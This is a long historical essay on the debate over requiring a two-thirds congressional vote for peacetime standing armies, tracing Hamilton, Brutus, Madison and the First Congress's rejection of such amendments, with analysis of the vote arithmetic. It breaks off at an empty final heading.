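Hamilton argued that if the Constitution barred Congress from raising troops in peacetime, the country could not prepare for an invasion: "We must receive the blow before we could even prepare to return it." Nations had largely stopped declaring war formally, so the government might have to wait for enemy soldiers to arrive before it could legally recruit its own. He did not think the militia could fill the gap because, in his view, relying on it had nearly lost the Americans their independence and had wasted millions.

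George Nicholas told the Virginia convention that relying on the militia was also unfair, because a poor man served as much as a rich one, and the rich man could pay a substitute to go instead. Regular troops were funded by taxes, which people paid according to their property.

A two-thirds rule would create a risk in the weeks or months before an attack, when a foreign power is assembling troops and members of Congress disagree about what it intends. A minority could then block the preparations that Hamilton wanted to protect. Once the enemy had invaded, the country would no longer be at peace and a simple majority would be enough. Congress would still have to meet and vote before it could raise an army, but that delay exists under any rule.

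#### Rules that governments break

Hamilton's last objection was that a government would break an unrealistic limit as soon as it felt it had to, and would then find it easier to break others. He gave two recent examples. Pennsylvania's bill of rights said that standing armies "ought not" to be kept up in peacetime, but the state had decided to raise troops because of disorders in one or two counties. Massachusetts had raised troops against an insurrection, Shays's Rebellion, without waiting for the consent of Congress that the Articles required, and Hamilton wrote that it "still keeps a corps in pay" to prevent another.

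Hamilton was out of date about Massachusetts. According to a modern editorial note to *The Federalist 25*, the legislature ordered in June 1787 that between 500 and 800 militiamen stay in two western counties for up to six more months. Governor Hancock had discharged all of them by mid-September, three months before Hamilton's essay appeared. Brutus replied that a force raised for six months looked "very little like a standing army," and that neither state had been at peace, because armed men were fighting the government in both.

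Pennsylvania is a poor example for Hamilton's purpose. The clause its legislature ignored was only declaratory, so the case is weak evidence of how a legislature would treat a firm rule. Massachusetts is more relevant, because the Articles required outside consent for state troops in peacetime and the state did not wait for it. It may not have needed consent, though, since the editors describe the men as militia, which the Articles allowed. Even if it did, that consent had to come from a different government, which might have been slow to act, whereas Congress could meet a two-thirds rule by finding more votes among its own members.

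Hamilton also told a story about Sparta, which did not allow anyone to serve as admiral twice. After a defeat at sea, Sparta's allies wanted Lysander, who had already held the post, so the Spartans named him vice-admiral and gave him the real command. Congress might get around a two-thirds rule in the same way if 60 per cent of its members were sure that the country was in danger. They could say that the new troops were not an army or that the country was not at peace.

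Madison agreed that such barriers were "worse than in vain," because he thought every necessary breach would become a precedent for unnecessary ones. The damage depends on how often the government would need to break the rule. That would happen often under a ban, since the country already needed frontier garrisons. It would happen less often under a two-thirds vote, and least often under a time limit that a simple majority could renew.

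### Brutus's alternative

Brutus accepted much of Hamilton's reasoning but denied that it showed Congress needed unlimited discretion. He admitted that a government could easily evade a rule that forbade keeping armies but allowed raising them in an emergency. He also admitted that an absolute ban outside wartime "would be improper," because the country needed garrisons and might have to prepare for an attack.

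*Brutus 9* pointed out that the Constitution already restricted other dangerous powers. The Constitution banned bills of attainder, laws that declare a particular person guilty of a crime, because they seldom did any good. It allowed Congress to suspend habeas corpus, a prisoner's right to challenge his detention in court, only when public safety required it during a rebellion or invasion. Brutus wanted a similar rule for armies, with exceptions for cases where they were useful.

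The clause he drafted in *Brutus 10* began by prohibiting a standing army or "troops of any description whatsoever," and then allowed:

- guards for the arsenals, and garrisons at frontier posts that it was absolutely necessary to hold;
- an army to repel an attack, if a foreign power threatened one.

Congress would need the assent of two-thirds of the members of both houses to raise even these troops in peacetime. Like Richard Henry Lee, Brutus counted all members, not just those present.

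If Spain gathered troops near Georgia, Congress could raise an army before the Spanish crossed the border, so Hamilton's complaint about waiting for the first blow would not apply. But two-thirds of the members would have to agree. A simple majority could avoid that requirement only by showing that the country was already at war. Announcing a threat would not be enough, because the requirement also covered troops raised against threats. If there was no threat, Congress could not station a new regiment in Philadelphia to keep order, even by a unanimous vote.

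Brutus's draft had a serious gap because it made an exception for foreign threats but none for rebellion, although a page later he defended Massachusetts for raising troops against one. He may have assumed that a country in rebellion was not at peace. But his opening prohibition was not limited to peacetime, so Congress would apparently have had to put down a rebellion with the militia alone. The conventions that asked for a larger vote closed the gap by leaving out his list of permitted uses. This also removed his protection against the regiment in Philadelphia, since two-thirds of Congress could approve troops for any purpose.

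### How far to trust Congress

Hamilton thought the two-year funding limit made further restrictions unnecessary. He argued in *The Federalist 26* that an army large enough to threaten the country's liberty would take years to build, so anyone plotting to build one would have to keep the conspiracy going through several elections. He also thought the army's growth would expose the plot, because the plotters could give no plausible reason for such an increase in peacetime.

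One essay earlier, Hamilton had written that it would be easy "to fabricate pretences of approaching danger." He relied on pretexts being convincing when he attacked limits on the army, but on their being unconvincing when he defended Congress. Both claims can be true, since a frontier scare might justify a regiment but not 30,000 men. However, neither argument rules out a gradual increase, with a new scare used to justify each regiment.

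Some opponents of standing armies doubted that regular votes would help at all. In *A Farmer, no. 1* (1788), a pseudonymous New Hampshire writer warned that armies whose "continuance" a legislature approves every year "soon get ingrafted into" the constitution. British history supported him, since Britain still had its army after almost a century of regular votes in Parliament.

In Virginia, Madison argued that the best protection was to make a standing army unnecessary by giving Congress control of the militia. Henry replied that this argument "demands a power, and denies the probability of its exercise." He said that if the convention gave Congress too little power, it could give more later, but if it gave too much, it could never take the excess back.

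Henry's warning about taking power back is persuasive, especially when the power is an army, but his assurance that Congress could always get more power later is less so. An invasion might come first, and nine days earlier Henry had argued that a small minority of the people could block any amendment, which would make adding powers as hard as removing them. A two-thirds vote partly avoids this difficulty because Congress would have the power to raise an army from the start and could use it without an amendment whenever enough members agreed.

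Federalists rejected that compromise too, and not only because it would let a minority overrule a majority. In November 1788, after four conventions had asked for a larger vote, the pseudonymous essay *Foreign Spectator VI* praised Massachusetts and South Carolina for leaving armies out of their requests. It argued that a man arming a friend against an assassin would be absurd to give him "only half a sword," especially if the man was well armed himself. The comparison fits Gerry's cap better than a two-thirds vote, which would have let Congress raise an army of any size if enough members agreed. Henry and Mason would also have disputed that the people would stay well armed, since they expected Congress to let the militia decay.

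## Why did the Bill of Rights leave these amendments out?

The First Congress met in New York in the spring of 1789, and very few of its members wanted to limit their own power over the army. According to Kenneth Bowling's *A Tub to the Whale* (1988), Antifederalists held ten of the 59 seats then filled in the House and two of the 22 in the Senate. The two senators were William Grayson and Richard Henry Lee, both of Virginia. Lee had proposed the first two-thirds rule for armies in 1787. North Carolina and Rhode Island had not yet ratified the Constitution, so they had no members in Congress.

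Most Federalists preferred not to discuss amendments that year. Madison, now a representative from Virginia, made them do so, and the discussion started from his own selection of the states' requests.

### What Madison chose

As late as August 1788, Madison wanted to try the Constitution for a few years before changing it. Bowling dates his change of mind to that autumn, after New York had called for a second general convention and North Carolina had refused to ratify. Madison was also running for the House. Patrick Henry had led the opposition that kept him out of the Senate, and had drawn his House district to make him lose again. Madison published letters promising to support amendments for "essential rights" and beat James Monroe by 1,308 votes to 972.

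Madison explained his reasons most frankly to Thomas Jefferson, then the American minister in Paris. Jefferson had told him in December 1787 that a bill of rights should protect people against standing armies, among other things. Madison replied in October 1788 that he had always favoured a bill of rights, but had not been anxious to add one "for any other reason than that it is anxiously desired by others." He also doubted that it would do much about armies, because no declaration on paper would stop Americans from keeping troops if Britain or Spain gradually built up forces nearby. In March 1789 he told Jefferson that some concessions would separate "the deluded opponents from their designing leaders."

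Madison presented his list to the House on 8 June 1789, in a speech printed in Teaching American History's *Debates over the Bill of Rights in the First Congress*. He wanted only provisions that no group of voters had seriously opposed and that two-thirds of Congress and three-fourths of the states would probably accept. He did not want "a door opened for a reconsideration of the whole structure of the Government." He said that some respectable people had opposed the Constitution because of its structure or the extent of its powers, but that the great mass of its opponents disliked it because it did not protect particular rights.

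Madison therefore took up most of the rights the states had asked for but only a few of the alterations. The two-thirds vote and the enlistment limit were alterations, so their absence is unsurprising. The absence of the warning against standing armies is harder to explain, because Virginia's convention had put that warning in its bill of rights, which Madison relied on heavily.

The seventeenth article of Virginia's bill of rights stated that the people have a right to bear arms and that a militia is the natural defence of a free state, that standing armies in peacetime are dangerous, and that the military should be under the civil power. The eighteenth article limited the quartering of soldiers in houses, and the nineteenth excused religious objectors from bearing arms. All three are in *Documents on the First Congress Debate on Arms and Militia*, which Jim Knoppow compiled from two printed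 collections. Madison used the arms and militia part of the seventeenth article, then the eighteenth, then the nineteenth without its requirement to pay for a substitute. He left out the seventeenth article's two sentences on standing armies and civil power, almost certainly on purpose.

Virginia's proposed warning against standing armies would have restricted Congress very little, because it made an exception for the community's protection. Madison had supported a similar warning at the Philadelphia convention, but the delegates voted it down, and Federalists had since spent much of their time arguing against limits on the army. Madison wanted only amendments to which nobody had seriously objected, and a clause on standing armies could not meet that test.

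Jefferson wrote on 28 August, after the House had finished voting, that he liked Madison's list "as far as it goes; but I should have been for going further." His own suggestions included a clause to disband troops automatically when their funding ran out.

### The House, 17 and 18 August

Madison's colleagues delayed considering his amendments for weeks. James Jackson of Georgia compared the Constitution to a ship still at the wharf, which no sensible merchant would rebuild before it had sailed. On 21 July the House referred the subject to a select committee with one member from each of the eleven states. Its chairman, John Vining of Delaware, said the committee had examined the states' other proposals and found some "superfluous or dangerous" and many contradictory. In a debate printed by Teaching American History, Thomas Tucker of South Carolina complained that the House had referred one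 such proposal "along with many others in the gross" and that the committee had declined to report on it.

The committee's report included clauses on the militia and on quartering, but nothing on standing armies. The House began debating the militia clause on 17 August as a Committee of the Whole, in which all members discuss a measure under looser rules before a formal vote.

In Teaching American History's transcript for that day, Elbridge Gerry, now a representative from Massachusetts, says that the purpose of a militia is "to prevent the establishment of a standing army, the bane of liberty." He feared that the exemption for religious objectors would let the government decide who counted as one, keep those people out of the militia, and then claim that it needed an army. He also objected to the draft's description of a militia as "the best security of a free state," because it implied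 that a standing army was the second best. He wanted to add the words "trained to arms" so that the government would have a duty to train the militia, but nobody seconded him.

Aedanus Burke of South Carolina then moved an addition to the clause. Under his motion:

- the Constitution would declare that a standing army of regular troops in peacetime is dangerous to public liberty;
- Congress could raise or keep one in peacetime only "from necessity, and for the security of the people";
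- even then, two-thirds of the members present in both houses would have to consent;
- the military would in all cases be subordinate to the civil authority.

Burke's version combined the warning in Virginia's bill of rights with the voting rule in Virginia's list of alterations. It was slightly stricter than Virginia's because it required necessity as well as the vote. His own state's convention had asked for nothing on armies.

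Vining objected on procedural grounds. He said the members had already settled the militia clause, so Burke could not add to it now, and a separate amendment would be new matter, when the House had sent them only the committee's report to consider. Burke answered that, given the rules and the "apparent disposition of the committee," he doubted he could get any amendment considered.

Thomas Hartley of Pennsylvania thought the motion was in order but gave the only recorded argument against its substance. He hoped Americans would always be content to let a majority govern. He never wanted a two-thirds or three-fourths requirement, since it might allow "a small minority to govern the whole Union." He was objecting to supermajorities in general and is not recorded as saying anything about armies. The members then rejected the motion by a majority of thirteen.

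The transcript gives no totals, but three other votes that day have full counts, of 46, 48 and 50 members. A margin of thirteen requires an odd number of voters, so the result was probably 17 to 30 or 18 to 31. Burke fell well short of both the simple majority he needed at that stage and the two-thirds, about 32 votes, needed for the House to propose the amendment to the states. Still, he seems to have had some Federalist support. Bowling counts only two Federalists who voted consistently with the ten Antifederalists, for a total of twelve, so at least five more members probably voted for Burke's motion.

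The next day, Gerry moved that the House consider every state amendment that the committee's report had left out, including the two-thirds vote and the enlistment limit. Tucker supported him, warning in the Teaching American History text for 18 August that many citizens expected the House to attend to these proposals, and that refusing might destroy the harmony among the members. According to Bowling, Tucker also threatened a second convention. The motion lost by 34 votes to 16. Tucker then moved to refer seventeen of the states' alterations to a new Committee of the Whole, and the House easily defeated that too. On 24 August the House sent seventeen articles to the Senate, none of which limited the size or existence of an army.

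### The Senate, 4 to 8 September

The Senate met behind closed doors. It did not open its ordinary sittings to the public until after a resolution of February 1794, according to an editor's note in the *History of the Proceedings and Debates of the Senate*. William Maclay of Pennsylvania kept a diary of what senators said, but he was ill in bed for all but the first day of the debate on amendments. That leaves the official journal, which lists motions and results without speeches, and a few letters.

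Lee wrote one of these letters on 28 August, before the debate had really begun. He complained that the House's amendments were "short of som essentials, as Election interference & Standing Army &c." It surprised him that some senators had wanted to postpone the whole subject until experience showed a need for amendments. If he couldn't get everything he wanted, he hoped to get at least "some bread."

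On 4 September a senator moved to add three passages from Virginia's requests to the end of the militia article. Lee very probably made the motion, since he told an acquaintance that week that he had made a proposal against peacetime armies "but could not carry it." The addition began by warning that standing armies are dangerous and stating that the military should be under the civil power. It would have barred Congress from raising a standing army or regular troops in peacetime without the consent of two-thirds of the members present in both houses, and it would have limited enlistment.

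The enlistment limit in this text makes little sense. It bars soldiers from enlisting "for any longer term than the continuance of the war," but doesn't mention four years or set a rule for peacetime. The most likely explanation is a copying mistake. Virginia's article used "longer term than" twice, first before "four years" and again before "the continuance of the war." A clerk who skipped from the first to the second would have produced exactly this wording. The text also left out Virginia's words "or kept up," so, read literally, it would have let Congress keep a wartime army after the war ended without a special vote.

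The Senate defeated the motion by nine votes to six. At least a fifth of the senators present had asked for a roll call, so the Quill Project's *Journal of the Senate* lists the votes by name.

| Vote on 4 September | Senators |
|---|---|
| Yes (6) | Butler (South Carolina), Grayson and Lee (Virginia), Gunn (Georgia), John Henry (Maryland), Wingate (New Hampshire) |
| No (9) | Carroll (Maryland), Dalton (Massachusetts), Ellsworth and Johnson (Connecticut), Elmer and Paterson (New Jersey), King and Schuyler (New York), Read (Delaware) |

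Four of the six who voted yes were Federalists. They were not simply following the Virginians, because the day before, only Lee and Grayson had supported a change to the article on speech and assembly. Five of the six came from Maryland or further south, and nobody from Virginia, South Carolina or Georgia voted no.

Both New York senators voted no, although their state's convention had asked for this two-thirds requirement and had told them to follow the spirit of its amendments in the meantime. New Hampshire had asked for three-fourths. Of its senators, Paine Wingate voted yes and John Langdon did not vote.

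The motion to add the words needed eight of the fifteen votes, and the enlarged article would then have needed ten. If North Carolina and Rhode Island had already joined the Union, four more senators would have been present. If all four had voted yes, the words would have been added by ten votes to nine, but the enlarged article would then have needed thirteen of the nineteen votes. If it had fallen short, supporters of a limit might have been left with neither the limit nor the militia article.

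The Senate turned to the states' other requests on 7 September. DocsTeach's *Motions A-D Proposing Amendments to the Constitution that Failed* reproduces the manuscripts of four failed motions on elections, trading monopolies, foreign titles and members of Congress in debt to the government. Each has "Negatived" written beneath it. On 8 September senators moved roughly twenty more amendments, most of them from Virginia's two lists. This time they proposed the two-thirds vote for armies on its own, with the words "raised or kept up" restored, as well as the full four-year enlistment limit. The Senate agreed to none of them. The journal lists no names for that day, so it is unknown whether the four Federalists voted for the army rule again.

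Lee wrote to Patrick Henry on 14 September that he had made every effort for Virginia's amendments, but "We might as well have attempted to move Mount Atlas upon our shoulders." He said that standing armies in peacetime and the unlimited power to tax "remain as they were." He called the idea of amending the Constitution after ratifying it a "delusion altogether," and said most Federalists had intended it to be one.

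These letters are good evidence of what Lee tried to do and how badly it went, but weaker evidence of why other senators opposed him. He was writing to a political ally who had expected this result, and he had a strong motive to portray the majority as insincere. No letter from any of the nine who voted no explains the vote of 4 September, so their reasons have to be inferred from what Federalists said elsewhere and from what Congress accepted and refused.

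### What survived

Virginia's military requests make a useful checklist, since most of the motions in Congress drew on them.

| Virginia's request in 1788 | What Congress did in 1789 |
|---|---|
| Right to bear arms, with praise of the militia | Adopted in shorter form, now the Second Amendment |
| Standing armies in peacetime are dangerous | House and Senate both rejected it |
| Military under the civil power | House and Senate both rejected it |
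| No quartering of soldiers in houses without consent in peacetime | Adopted, now the Third Amendment |
| Religious objectors may pay for a substitute | House adopted an exemption without payment, Senate removed it |
| Two-thirds vote for a peacetime army | House rejected it once, Senate twice |
| Four-year limit on enlistment | Senate rejected it |
| States may arm their own militia if Congress fails to | Senate rejected it |

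The Second Amendment contains what remains of Virginia's seventeenth article. The Senate cut the description of the militia as "composed of the body of the people" and changed "the best security of a free state" to "necessary to the security of a free State." The new wording removed the comparison with a standing army that had bothered Gerry, along with any hint that the militia was an alternative to one. Gerry and Virginia's convention had both valued the militia as a substitute for regular troops, but under the final text Congress may keep as many regulars as it likes, provided it does not infringe the right to bear arms.

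The Third Amendment forbids the government to quarter soldiers in a house in peacetime without the owner's consent, and in wartime except as a law prescribes. It does not limit the number of soldiers. Two representatives tried to strengthen it on 17 August. Thomas Sumter of South Carolina wanted to require the owner's consent in wartime too, and lost by sixteen votes. Gerry wanted to allow only a civil magistrate to quarter troops in wartime, as New York's convention had asked, and lost by 35 votes to 13. Hartley thought it dangerous to let one official keep a division of troops standing for hours in bad weather.

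The only other mention of the army in the Bill of Rights is in the Fifth Amendment, which exempts military cases from the grand jury requirement. That exemption accommodates the army's needs rather than limiting the army.

Congress's refusal to say that the military should be under the civil power is the strangest of these decisions, because hardly anyone in 1789 disagreed with the principle. Bowling notes that Roger Sherman of Connecticut reportedly opposed the clause in the select committee, and a draft report in Sherman's name covers the militia and quartering without mentioning it. Nobody recorded his reasons. Federalists may have thought the clause unnecessary, since the Constitution already put an elected President in command and gave Congress control of the money. Burke and the senator who proposed the clause also each combined it with a two-thirds vote requirement, so members who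 disliked the requirement had to reject both. The Senate's rules allowed any member to have a question divided, but the journal shows a single vote on the whole motion.

### Why Congress refused

The simplest explanation is that Federalists had enough votes to block them. They outnumbered their opponents by almost five to one in the House and ten to one in the Senate, and an amendment needed two-thirds of both. The House votes fit this explanation well. Gerry's motion of 18 August won 16 votes, and his attempt three days later to limit Congress to powers "expressly" given to it won 17, with 32 against, according to DocsTeach's *House Journal, First Session, First Congress*. Burke's estimated 17 or 18 votes is about the same, so the same members may have supported every serious restriction on Congress, with nobody else joining them.

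The Antifederalists had too few votes to force a limit through. But the Federalist majority that approved protections for speech, juries and religion could have approved an army clause too, and four Federalist senators were willing to. The remaining explanations concern why the other Federalists were not.

#### War on the frontier

Congress was considering military force while it worked on the amendments. In late August the Senate advised President Washington on a land dispute between Georgia and the Creek nation. Commissioners were to threaten the Creeks with "the arms of the Union" if they found that the land had been fairly ceded and the Creeks then refused to confirm it. On 29 September, just after finishing the amendments, Congress passed an act continuing the small army it had inherited from the Confederation. The act, printed by GovInfo, also let the President call out militia to protect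 settlers from attack. Washington had insisted on action, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, Congress officially creates the U.S. Army*.

None of this shows that frontier war defeated the amendments. The recorded House debate on Burke's motion does not mention it. James Gunn voted for the limit even though his state, Georgia, had the most immediate reason to want federal troops. He may have thought that a war with the Creeks would not count as peacetime. The act of 29 September was also set to expire at the end of Congress's next session, so members were evidently willing to put an end date on the army by ordinary law.

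The pressure for a larger army came later. George Washington University's *Birth of the Nation* describes western settlers' calls for more troops in 1790 and General Josiah Harmar's defeat that October. Maclay was still protesting that the Constitution had never contemplated a standing army. Frontier war would be a much better explanation for the rejection of Burke's motion if Congress had voted on it in 1791.

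#### Majority rule

Hartley's argument is the only recorded reason anyone in Congress gave against the two-thirds vote, and the Senate's decisions are consistent with it. On 8 September the senators also rejected Virginia's proposed supermajorities for navigation laws and commercial treaties, as one would expect if they objected to supermajorities in general.

Northern senators had a less principled reason to refuse the supermajority proposals, however. Southerners wanted the two-thirds vote on navigation laws because they feared a northern majority would favour its own shipowners. Bowling finds sectional motives behind most, but not all, of the supermajority proposals. The vote of 4 September split largely by region, with the northern states almost solidly against. If the senators had been following a principle about majorities, the split should have been more random. Perhaps northerners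 expected to be in the majority and southerners did not, so each side adopted the view of majority rule that suited it.

The principle also does not apply to everything Congress rejected. The enlistment limit, the warning against standing armies and the clause on civil power required no special vote, so their opponents must have had some other objection, at least when the Senate voted on the enlistment limit by itself.

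#### A tub for the whale

Bowling's title comes from a custom Jonathan Swift described, in which sailors who met a whale threw it an empty tub to distract it from the ship. In Bowling's account, the ship was the new government, the tub was Madison's amendments on rights, and the whale was the movement to amend the government's structure, above all through a second convention. Madison's amendments would satisfy most ordinary Antifederalists, leaving their leaders with too few followers to demand real changes in the government's powers, including its power over the army.

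There is strong evidence that Madison proposed his amendments to head off a second convention. He gave notice of them on 4 May, the day before the House received Virginia's application for one. He told a sceptical friend in Pennsylvania that they would keep Antifederalist leaders from blowing "the trumpet for a second Convention." In the debate of 8 June, his colleague John Page warned that if the House delayed, people would "clamor for a new convention" and stop trusting their representatives. Even Gerry, who had refused to sign the Constitution, said that a new convention might lose some of its best features.

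People on both sides at the time called the amendments a tub to the whale, meaning a diversion. George Mason predicted in July that Madison would offer "Milk & Water Propositions" as such a tub. Burke told the House on 15 August that the amendments were "frothy and full of wind" and served the same purpose. Before Madison's speech, the Federalist George Clymer wondered whether Madison would offer a mere tub or cut away something essential. Afterwards he wrote with relief that Madison had "proved a tub." Mason and Clymer were on opposite sides but agreed in private about the amendments' purpose, so they were probably right.

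Fear of a convention seems to have moved Madison much more than his colleagues. Most Federalists had stopped worrying once they won the elections, and when Tucker threatened a convention in August, 34 of 50 members still voted against him. Madison needed a two-thirds majority from members who thought amendments were a waste of time. He used a lukewarm letter of support from Washington and gave up things he cared about, such as placing the amendments within the text of the Constitution instead of at the end.

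The warning that standing armies are dangerous and the clause on civil power would probably have failed even without a two-thirds vote attached to them, because both were statements of principle, which Madison's reluctant allies disliked in general. The warning was popular and would have bound nobody, so it looks like an ideal concession if Madison wanted to calm the opposition without giving up much. But other statements of principle also failed. Madison had proposed to open the Constitution with a declaration that all power comes from the people, and the select committee cut most of it before the House removed the rest. The Senate struck out a House article on the separation of powers, and on 8 September it refused a series of Virginia's declarations about natural rights and the purposes of government.

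The two-thirds requirement failed because Federalists thought it would limit Congress's power to raise an army. Madison wrote to Edmund Randolph that his amendments touched "the structure & stamina" of the government as little as possible, and he and his allies had gone to Philadelphia partly to obtain the power to raise an army by an ordinary vote. In June and July 1789 a New York newspaper reprinted the Foreign Spectator essays, one of which had compared a limited army power to half a sword. Members who held that view would have voted against Burke whether or not they feared a second convention or supported majority rule.

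The strategy succeeded. Virginia's Antifederalist leaders remained unhappy, but many of their followers accepted the Constitution and even praised Madison for the amendments. At the end of 1789, a proposal in the state's legislature to ask Congress for the rest of the convention's requests, including the two-thirds vote and the enlistment limit, failed by one vote. North Carolina's new representatives tried without success in March and May 1790 to bring before the House their convention's shorter list, which still included the four-year enlistment limit.

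## How would a two-thirds vote have worked, and would it have bound Congress?

If adopted, the rule that Virginia, New York and North Carolina requested would have meant that a peacetime army needed the votes of two-thirds of the members present in each house, rather than the majority required for an ordinary bill. How much this restricted Congress would have depended on how many members attended, how often they had to vote on the army, and whether Congress agreed that the country was at peace.

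### Counting the votes

With all thirteen states in the Union, the House had 65 seats and the Senate 26, so a quorum was 33 representatives and 14 senators.

| Rule | House, to pass | House, to block | Senate, to pass | Senate, to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority, everyone present | 33 | 33 | 14 | 13 |
| Two-thirds, everyone present | 44 | 22 | 18 | 9 |
| Three-fourths of all members | 49 | 17 | 20 | 7 |
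| Two-thirds of those present, bare quorum | 22 | 12 | 10 | 5 |

The 13 senators in the simple-majority row could have blocked a bill only if the Vice President did not break the tie in its favour. An army bill has to pass both houses, so its opponents need the blocking number in only one. Under a two-thirds rule, nine senators could have stopped an army that all 65 representatives wanted.

The word "present" weakens the rule a good deal, because it would let 22 members create an army in a bare quorum. That is about a third of the whole House, which could only block an army if everyone attended, and it is fewer than the 33 votes an ordinary bill needs in a full House. Virginia's rule guaranteed broad agreement only among the members in the room, who might not be typical of the rest.

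Counting all members has the opposite fault. In *The Federalist 75* (1788), Hamilton defended the Constitution's treaty rule, which requires two-thirds of the senators present. He argued that requiring two-thirds of all senators would often, because of absences, "amount in practice to a necessity of unanimity." That was an exaggeration for two-thirds but nearly right for three-fourths. The Teaching American History transcript for 17 August 1789, the day the House rejected Aedanus Burke's motion, records a vote of 22 to 24 by 46 members. The House then had 59 seats filled, so three-fourths of all members would have been 45, and an army bill put to those 46 could have passed with at most one vote against.

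The choice of method also affects whether opponents need to attend. If the rule requires two-thirds of all members, an opponent's absence has the same effect as a vote against the army. If it requires two-thirds of those present, he has to attend but need not vote, because everyone present counts toward the total of which supporters need two-thirds.

New Hampshire's phrase, three-fourths of the members of each branch, seems to mean all members, including those absent. But the Constitution uses similar words for overriding a veto, "two thirds of that House," and the Supreme Court held in *Missouri Pacific Railway Co. v. Kansas* (1919) that these mean two-thirds of the members present, provided there is a quorum. A later court might have read New Hampshire's rule the same way, so that fewer votes would have been needed to keep an army.

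A two-thirds rule would also have taken away most of the President's say over peacetime armies. Two-thirds of both houses can override his veto, and under Virginia's rule any army bill that reached him would already have had that much support. His veto would have stood only if it changed some members' minds. The power to refuse an army would largely have passed from a President elected by the whole country to just over a third of either house.

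### What "kept up" would have added

Burke's motion said that an army should not be "raised or kept up" in peacetime without a two-thirds vote, and Virginia's article also covered both raising an army and keeping one up. The limit on keeping up an army would have had more effect than the limit on raising one.

Suppose that 46 of 65 representatives approve a new regiment in peacetime, and the Senate agrees. Two years later, only 35 representatives still want it. If the two-thirds rule covers only raising troops, the regiment stays, because its 30 opponents lack the majority they would need to pass a law disbanding it. The 35 supporters must still vote for its pay every two years, which takes only a simple majority.

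If the rule also covers keeping troops, the 35 supporters are nine votes short of the 44 they need to renew the regiment. The regiment then loses its authority without the 30 opponents having to pass anything. The words "kept up" therefore turn a voting rule into something close to a lapse rule.

None of the texts specifies when Congress must hold the second vote. A majority that wanted to keep the regiment could argue that the original consent lasted until Congress withdrew it. If so, the 30 opponents would never get a chance to block the regiment's renewal. Their best reply would be that this reading makes "kept up" almost redundant, since an army once lawfully raised would need no further consent. Each new Congress might have to consent again, or the two-thirds requirement might apply to the two-year appropriation, which Congress has to pass anyway.

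Tying consent to appropriations would have been the most practical of these options, because it would have set a date for the vote that nobody could postpone. But the drafters did not put this in the text. Members who wanted the army would have been in the majority, so they would probably have settled the question in their own favour. The drafters could have prevented this by adding a few words limiting each consent to two years.

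The drafters also did not say whether soldiers in a regiment that no longer had Congress's consent would go home that day or when their enlistments ran out. Jefferson's suggestion that troops should disband automatically when their funding expired was better on this point, because it specified what would happen at the deadline.

### The objection to minority rule

Thomas Hartley objected in the House that a two-thirds requirement might let a small minority govern the whole Union. Hamilton and Madison had already made this argument at greater length.

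Hamilton argued against supermajority rules in *The Federalist 22* (1787), while attacking the nine-state rule in the Articles of Confederation. To give a minority a veto, he wrote, is "to subject the sense of the greater number to that of the lesser." He thought such rules reassured people because they noticed only the bad measures that a large vote would stop, and forgot "how much good may be prevented." When an emergency requires action, he argued, a determined minority can force the majority to give in or do nothing.

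He also argued that a two-thirds rule would make foreign corruption easier. His example was a war in which the United States needed peace but its ally wanted to fight on. If making peace took two-thirds of the votes, the ally could prevent it by bribing or persuading only a third of the members. The argument applies particularly well to armies, because a power that wanted the United States to stay unarmed would have had the same advantage. In a full Senate, Britain or Spain would have needed nine senators to block a standing army under Virginia's rule, and thirteen or fourteen under a simple majority.

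Madison viewed supermajority requirements more favorably in *The Federalist 58* (1788), conceding that they could protect particular interests and hinder hasty measures. But he thought the disadvantages were greater, because whenever the public good required new laws or active measures, power would pass to the minority. Even if the requirement covered only certain subjects, a self-interested minority could use it to escape its fair share of a burden or, in an emergency, to "extort unreasonable indulgences."

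In April 1792, the House was looking for money to protect the frontier. Members proposed a duty on imported cotton, which would have helped southern planters, and the debate shifted from the frontier to the merits of southern cotton. The House split largely by region, and the Speaker's vote defeated the duty. If the troops themselves had required a two-thirds vote, about a third of the House could have demanded a duty like this in return for its consent.

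#### Replies to the objection

The easiest reply is that the Constitution already requires two-thirds votes for some decisions, including treaties. Hamilton and Madison had defended those requirements, so they could not object to all of them. This answers Hartley, who said he never wished to see two-thirds or three-fourths required, but it does not show that votes on armies should need two-thirds. Defence is a continuing need, while the country rarely has to remove a President or expel a member of Congress and can usually do without it.

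A better reply is that a two-thirds rule would have let 22 representatives block a peacetime army, but not raise one, choose its commander or send it anywhere. Whether that power is dangerous depends on whether wrongly refusing an army is easier to correct than wrongly creating one. Congress can approve a regiment a month after wrongly refusing it, though an enemy may arrive in the meantime. A large army created by mistake may be harder to undo, if its officers refuse to disband it or the government uses the soldiers against its critics.

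The American law professors John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport generalized this kind of reasoning in *Supermajority Rules as a Constitutional Solution* (1999). They argued that requiring a supermajority makes sense where simple majorities tend to pass too many harmful laws, and their main example was government spending. On this view, a two-thirds rule should be judged by the measures it blocks, those supported by more than half the members but less than two-thirds. It has no effect on an army that nearly everyone wants, or on one that most members oppose.

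Some simple arithmetic shows what the disagreement turns on. Take all the peacetime armies that would win between half and two-thirds of the votes, and call the share of them that the country really needs *g*. Let *b* be the harm of going without a needed army, and *h* the harm of having an unneeded one. The rule does more good than harm when

(1 − *g*) × *h* > *g* × *b*.

If an unneeded army is four times as harmful as the lack of a needed one, the rule is worth having as long as more than a fifth of these disputed armies are unneeded. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, more than half must be unneeded. Patrick Henry and Hamilton could have accepted this formula and still voted differently. Henry thought the harm from an unneeded army was enormous, because a free people might never recover from it. Hamilton thought the harm from lacking a needed army was large, and that a majority of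 Congress would seldom support an army without good reason.

The formula leaves out bargaining, which could count for or against a two-thirds rule. A minority that can block an army might trade its votes for a cotton duty, as Madison feared, or it might insist on a smaller force with an end date, which is what supporters of a limit wanted.

#### Which regions could have blocked an army

Southerners had an obvious reason to like two-thirds votes. Under the first distribution of seats, the five states from Maryland southward had 29 of the 65 representatives and 10 of the 26 senators. That was too few to defeat a measure by themselves under majority rule, but enough to block an army in either house under a two-thirds rule. In the House, Virginia, the two Carolinas and Georgia could have blocked one without Maryland, since they had 23 seats and needed 22.

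New Hampshire's three-fourths rule would have given New England the same blocking power. The region's four states had 17 representatives, exactly the number needed to block a measure, and eight senators, one more than needed. This was probably a coincidence, since the fraction seems to have come from William Paca of Maryland, who had no reason to favor New England.

Regional advantage explains the southern demand for a two-thirds vote on navigation laws better than the demand for one on armies, because a frontier army would protect settlers in Georgia and North Carolina as well as those on the Ohio. The House did not divide neatly by region or party when it voted on the frontier army in 1792. Madison voted for the larger army even though he distrusted regular troops. A southern senator in 1789 may have wanted as many vetoes as he could get, without expecting to use this one against the North.

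### How the early army acts would have fared

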